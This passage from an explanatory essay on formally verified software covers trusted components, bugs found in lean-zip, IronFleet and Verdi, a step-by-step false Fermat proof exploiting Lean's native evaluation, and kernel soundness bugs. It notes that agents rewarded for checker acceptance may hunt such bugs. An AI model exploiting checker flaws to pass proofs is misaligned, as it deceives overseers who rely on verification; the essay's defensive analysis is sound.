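For the same reason, the team needs a new proof about the machine code if it changes one line of the login check or installs a new version of the compiler, because either change produces a different binary. A proof about source code still holds after a change of compiler, and Cryspen's proofs for Signal rerun automatically, so engineers learn at once if a change breaks them. Agents may be able to adapt most of an old binary proof, since most of the instructions will be similar. Until they do, the team can keep running the old version, which still has its guarantee, unless the change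 was an urgent security fix.

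## What the proofs take on trust, and where verified software failed

A proof about the login check depends on things it does not check, such as the description of the processor and the program that checked the proof. The guarantee holds only if all of these are correct, and together they are called the trusted computing base. What it includes depends on whether the proof is about source code or the finished binary.

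| Component | Its role in the login check | Proof about source code | Proof about the binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Defines when the answer is "in" | Trusted | Trusted |
| Definition of the programming language | Gives each line of source a meaning | Trusted | Not needed |
| Compiler, assembler and linker | Turn the source into a file of instructions | Trusted | Not needed |
| Runtime (support code that, for example, sets memory aside) | Makes room for the typed password | Trusted | Proved, if it is inside the file |
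| Model of the processor | Describes what each instruction does | Not needed | Trusted |
| Model of the operating system | Describes what Linux does when the program starts or asks for data | Trusted, if the program uses Linux | Trusted |
| Proof checker | Accepts or rejects the proof | Trusted | Trusted |
| Hardware | Runs the instructions | Trusted | Trusted |

Verifying the binary removes the need to trust the compiler, but the proof then relies on a model of the machine. Keles favours this but thinks it solves only a small part of the problem, since the models of the machine and of a Linux process are large and need checking too. Suppose the model says a comparison instruction uses all 64 bits of a number, but the real chip uses only 32. A proof could then show that the login check refuses every wrong password, even though the chip would accept some of them. The worry is realistic, since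 the xv6 project found a mistake in the official description of RISC-V.

The proof checker can be fairly small. Lean turns whatever a person or an agent writes into one explicit proof in its basic logic, which a component called the kernel then checks. The kernel should reject any invalid proof caused by bugs in the tools that built it, so nobody has to trust those tools. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that this applies only when the proof is the product. Anyone who compiles and runs a verified Lean program also depends on Lean's compiler, its C++ runtime, and usually LLVM.

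### A verified compression library

Lean-zip is a program of that sort. Ten AI agents built this version of the compression library zlib in Lean and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems, in simplified form, is that for every piece of data d smaller than about a gigabyte and every compression level k,

decompress(compress(d, k)) = d.

The lean-zip library has a proof that compressing data and then decompressing it always returns the original. Two functions that copied their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so it is not enough without the library's other proofs. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself, whereas an attacker can send a file made in any way.

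*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of the library in April 2026. Its author removed the theorems and documentation before asking a Claude agent to find faults, so that the agent would not learn the code was verified and then give up early. Claude started 16 fuzzers and wrote 48 attack files modelled on known flaws in zlib. The fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times over about 19 hours.

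They found no memory faults in the verified code. Claude, which still hadn't been told about the proofs, called it "one of the most memory-safe codebases I've analyzed" and credited Lean's type system, so the result may be partly due to the choice of language rather than the theorems.

However, the fuzzers did find two bugs elsewhere. The more serious one was in Lean's runtime and affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. To store n bytes, the runtime sets aside 24 + n bytes, with the first 24 for a header. But the largest number that fits in 64 bits is 2⁶⁴ − 1, and a sum that goes past it starts again from zero. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, then

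24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which becomes 23.

The runtime therefore sets aside 23 bytes, too few even for the header, and then reads data into them as if there were room for 2⁶⁴ − 1. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger this if it lists the size of its contents as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. No theorem about lean-zip's own code could have revealed the bug, because every such theorem assumes the runtime works.

The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, and nobody had proved anything about that part. If a small archive lists the size of its contents as several exabytes, lean-zip tries to allocate that much memory and crashes. The ordinary unzip program first compares the listed size with the size of the file.

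That one comparison would have protected lean-zip from both malicious files, but other Lean programs would still have had the faulty runtime. The agents had proved the difficult mathematics of compression but not the archive reader, which is the first code to process an untrusted archive.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Lean-zip's bugs resemble earlier ones in verified software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of the same data on several servers. Each had a machine-checked proof. Fonseca and colleagues read the code, tested it with unreliable networks and disks, and found 16 bugs.

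| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The shim layer, unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi removed its old saved data before the new copy was safely on the disk, so a crash in between lost it |
| The verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |
| The specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out one request twice |
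| The protocols that keep the copies consistent | 0 | |

The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is impressive, since these protocols are notoriously hard to program and the researchers spent more than eight months on a search that covered them. A year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems contained 12 protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were much larger and had far more users.

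They also explain that the proofs helped so much because a verified component can violate its proved property only if the code has a mistake and the specification or the verifier has another that happens to hide it. A single mistake in the shim layer is enough to cause a failure.

One of the 11 bugs occurred while a server was running verified code. When another server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that listed the missing requests called itself so many times that it ran out of stack. The proof did not cover the function's memory use. Nine years later, the first compressor that GPT-6 Astra wrote in Djinnlang failed in the same way.

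The fault in IronFleet's build tool is especially relevant to people who look only at results. When the prover crashed, the verifier printed its usual summary, which counted no errors, and then a message about the crash. The build tool stopped reading after the summary, so it reported that any program had passed, even one that asserted something false, and built the binary. A packaging mistake that combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries triggered the fault.

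A simple precaution is to check that the verifier rejects a program that is certainly wrong. Anybody can do this without reading the real program. Fonseca and colleagues included such checks in a set of tests that detected 13 of the 16 bugs. The tests covered only the unverified parts and the places where they meet the verified ones. These connecting parts typically had a few hundred lines, in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines.

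IronFleet's developers disputed that the gap in their specification was a bug. Their server ignored repeated requests, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to turn this off, the altered server still passed verification. The developers said they had known about the gap and had never guaranteed that repeated requests would be ignored, and they added a comment to make that clear. Both sides had a point, but a server that passed this verification could still process a customer's payment twice.

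### A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

The study left out bugs in the core of the verifier, the operating system and the hardware. In 2026, AI models helped people find several bugs in the tools that check proofs. One of the bugs let a checker accept a very short, invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Anthropic's valid Lean proof of the theorem has 13 million lines.

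In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed Lean marking the false one as checked. The company had been trying out a new code-review method with GPT-5.6 when it found a fault in a function that cuts a piece out of a text string. It used the fault as follows:

1. It asked for one byte at an enormous position, far beyond the end of the string "a truly marvelous proof".
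2. By the function's definition in Lean's logic, the answer is an empty string. Lean's ordinary evaluation follows the definition and proves this.
3. The compiled version of the function returns the whole string. Lean also has a faster method, called native evaluation, that runs compiled code and accepts its answer. This "proves" that the piece is "a truly marvelous proof".
4. The two results together imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one, which is a contradiction.

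Anything follows from a contradiction. If a statement P is true, then "P or Fermat's Last Theorem" is true as well. If P is also false, then Fermat's Last Theorem must be true.

The kernel correctly checked a proof that relied on a false axiom. Native evaluation adds its answer to the proof as an axiom, a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and the list for this one had the three standard axioms of Lean's logic and a fourth whose name included "native_decide", the name of the fast method. A reader who knew to ask for the list would have become suspicious, but the blue check marks in the editor would have fooled anyone who relied on them alone.

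Proofs by native evaluation used to share one general axiom about trusting the compiler. In *Heads up*, Breitner (2026) announced a change that gives each computation its own axiom, so a proof's list of axioms now shows exactly which answers it takes from compiled code.

About 90 minutes after the report, Lean's developers proposed a fix for the part of the fault that made memory unsafe, and they adopted it about 90 minutes after that. The compiled function did not agree with its definition until the fifth day.

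For software, the disagreement matters even when a proof avoids native evaluation. If a login check in Lean used this function to pick the password out of a request, a proof would rely on its definition, but the server would run the compiled version. An attacker who could choose the position might make the program do something the theorem ruled out. A proof about the binary would avoid this problem.

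### Bugs in the kernel

The kernel itself had failed two months earlier. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. The kernel accepted the proof, and so did nanoda, a separate checker written in another programming language.

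According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof got through only because of two unrelated bugs, one in the official kernel and one in a week-old version of nanoda. The kernel skipped a check on one part of certain type definitions. Nanoda made that check, but the old version failed to check a name elsewhere, so it accepted the expression that the kernel never inspected. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen a report of nanoda's bug.

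On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false proof to its essentials and reported the kernel bug, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof, because its developers had fixed nanoda's own bug a week earlier.

Ordinary work was very unlikely to trigger this fault. Lean's usual interface checks the skipped part, so triggering the fault required bypassing that interface and sending a specially made definition directly to the kernel. But an agent that is rewarded when the checker accepts a proof has a reason to look for such routes, just as agents look for ways around faulty tests. In Openwall (2026), a security notice about the bug, de Moura warns that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

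AI models are also good at helping people find kernel bugs first. Six days before the Collatz fix, Lean (2026) repaired another kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's next full release fixed several more. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have had such bugs too.

### How much a second checker adds

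The checker lean4lean had the same bug that allowed the false Collatz proof, because its developers had adapted that part of the code from the official kernel. Nanoda's developer wrote its code separately, so getting a false proof past both Nanoda and the official kernel required a bug in each.

In late November 2026, Lean's Kernel Arena, a public comparison of proof checkers, listed 36 checkers, including variants and the official kernel. It tested them on 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all of them, but several other checkers accepted at least one, and one of them accepted six. A team should look up a checker's record before relying on it, though even a perfect score covers only the tricks people have already thought of.

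The extra check takes little computing time. By the arena's estimate, nanoda needs 16 minutes of processor time to check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, compared with 34 minutes for the official kernel.

### Comparing the proof with the intended statement

A valid proof may still prove the wrong thing. Lean's reference manual describes four levels of checking, each stricter than the one before.

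| Check | What it newly catches | What it still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Blue check marks in the editor | Gaps in the proof of this theorem | Everything the theorem builds on |
| Listing the axioms | Unfinished proofs and added axioms anywhere underneath | That no code slipped a theorem past the kernel |
| Running lean4checker, which sends the stored proofs through the kernel again | Theorems that nobody ever checked | The format of the stored files, and the computer that built them |
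| Running comparator with an external checker | Deliberate deception, and bugs that the checkers do not share | The statement of the theorem, and comparator itself |

Comparator starts from a statement a person has written or approved, kept where the agent can't access it. It builds the agent's proof inside a sandbox, because building a Lean project can run any code the project contains. It then exports the proof, runs one or more checkers on it outside the sandbox, and confirms that the theorem matches the approved statement.

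The manual classes proofs as honest or malicious and counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. But it also suggests that only high-risk cases need comparator. For a team that reads neither the code nor the proofs, treating the proofs as malicious seems the better advice to follow, particularly since comparator runs automatically.

No checker can tell whether the approved statement means what its reader thinks. Suppose the owner of the login page finally asks for a limit on guesses, and the specification allows another guess whenever

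5 − failures ≥ 0.

In ordinary arithmetic this blocks the account after six failures, since 5 − 6 is less than zero. But Lean's natural numbers, the usual choice for counting, have no negative values, and subtraction stops at zero, so 5 − 6 = 0. The condition therefore always holds, and the attacker can keep guessing forever. The kernel, nanoda and comparator would all correctly accept a proof that the program follows this rule.

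### What still needs a human reader

Keles also thinks that proofs need no human review, but that the definitions they use, the models of the machine and the provers do. He considers a bug report easier to trust than a proof because anybody can try the one bad input it describes. A proof covers every input, and a mistake in any trusted part may invalidate it.

His rule about naming the proved property is partly a response to how easy proofs have become to produce. When a proof took years, people could assume that the researchers had chosen a theorem worth the effort, and other experts examined it and built on it. Even the systems verified this way had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has since multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, and expert review cannot keep up.

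A dispute over Cryspen's cryptographic libraries shows why the label "verified" causes trouble. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in three of the libraries. Symbolic Software quotes Cryspen as answering that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Symbolic Software is a party to the dispute, so its account may be one-sided. Both companies may be describing the bugs accurately while disagreeing about which code counts as verified. But customers run the whole library, so they need to know which functions have proofs and what was proved about them.

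The usual reply to such worries, and a strong one, is that a small trusted part is much easier to inspect than a whole program. In the Signal project, people had to review only about 1% of the code. Many proofs also share the same kernel and processor model, so experts can examine those two parts once for everyone. When Lean's developers repaired the kernel in July, every user could install the repair, much as every FORTRAN user benefited from each correction card.

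The specification and the connecting code don't have this advantage. All three systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied had shim layers built specially for them, with no other users to find the bugs. The login check's rule about guesses is also specific to its owner, and even a careful reader could misunderstand its single line. The owner can test the rule with an example, such as whether it permits a seventh guess, without knowing how Lean subtracts.
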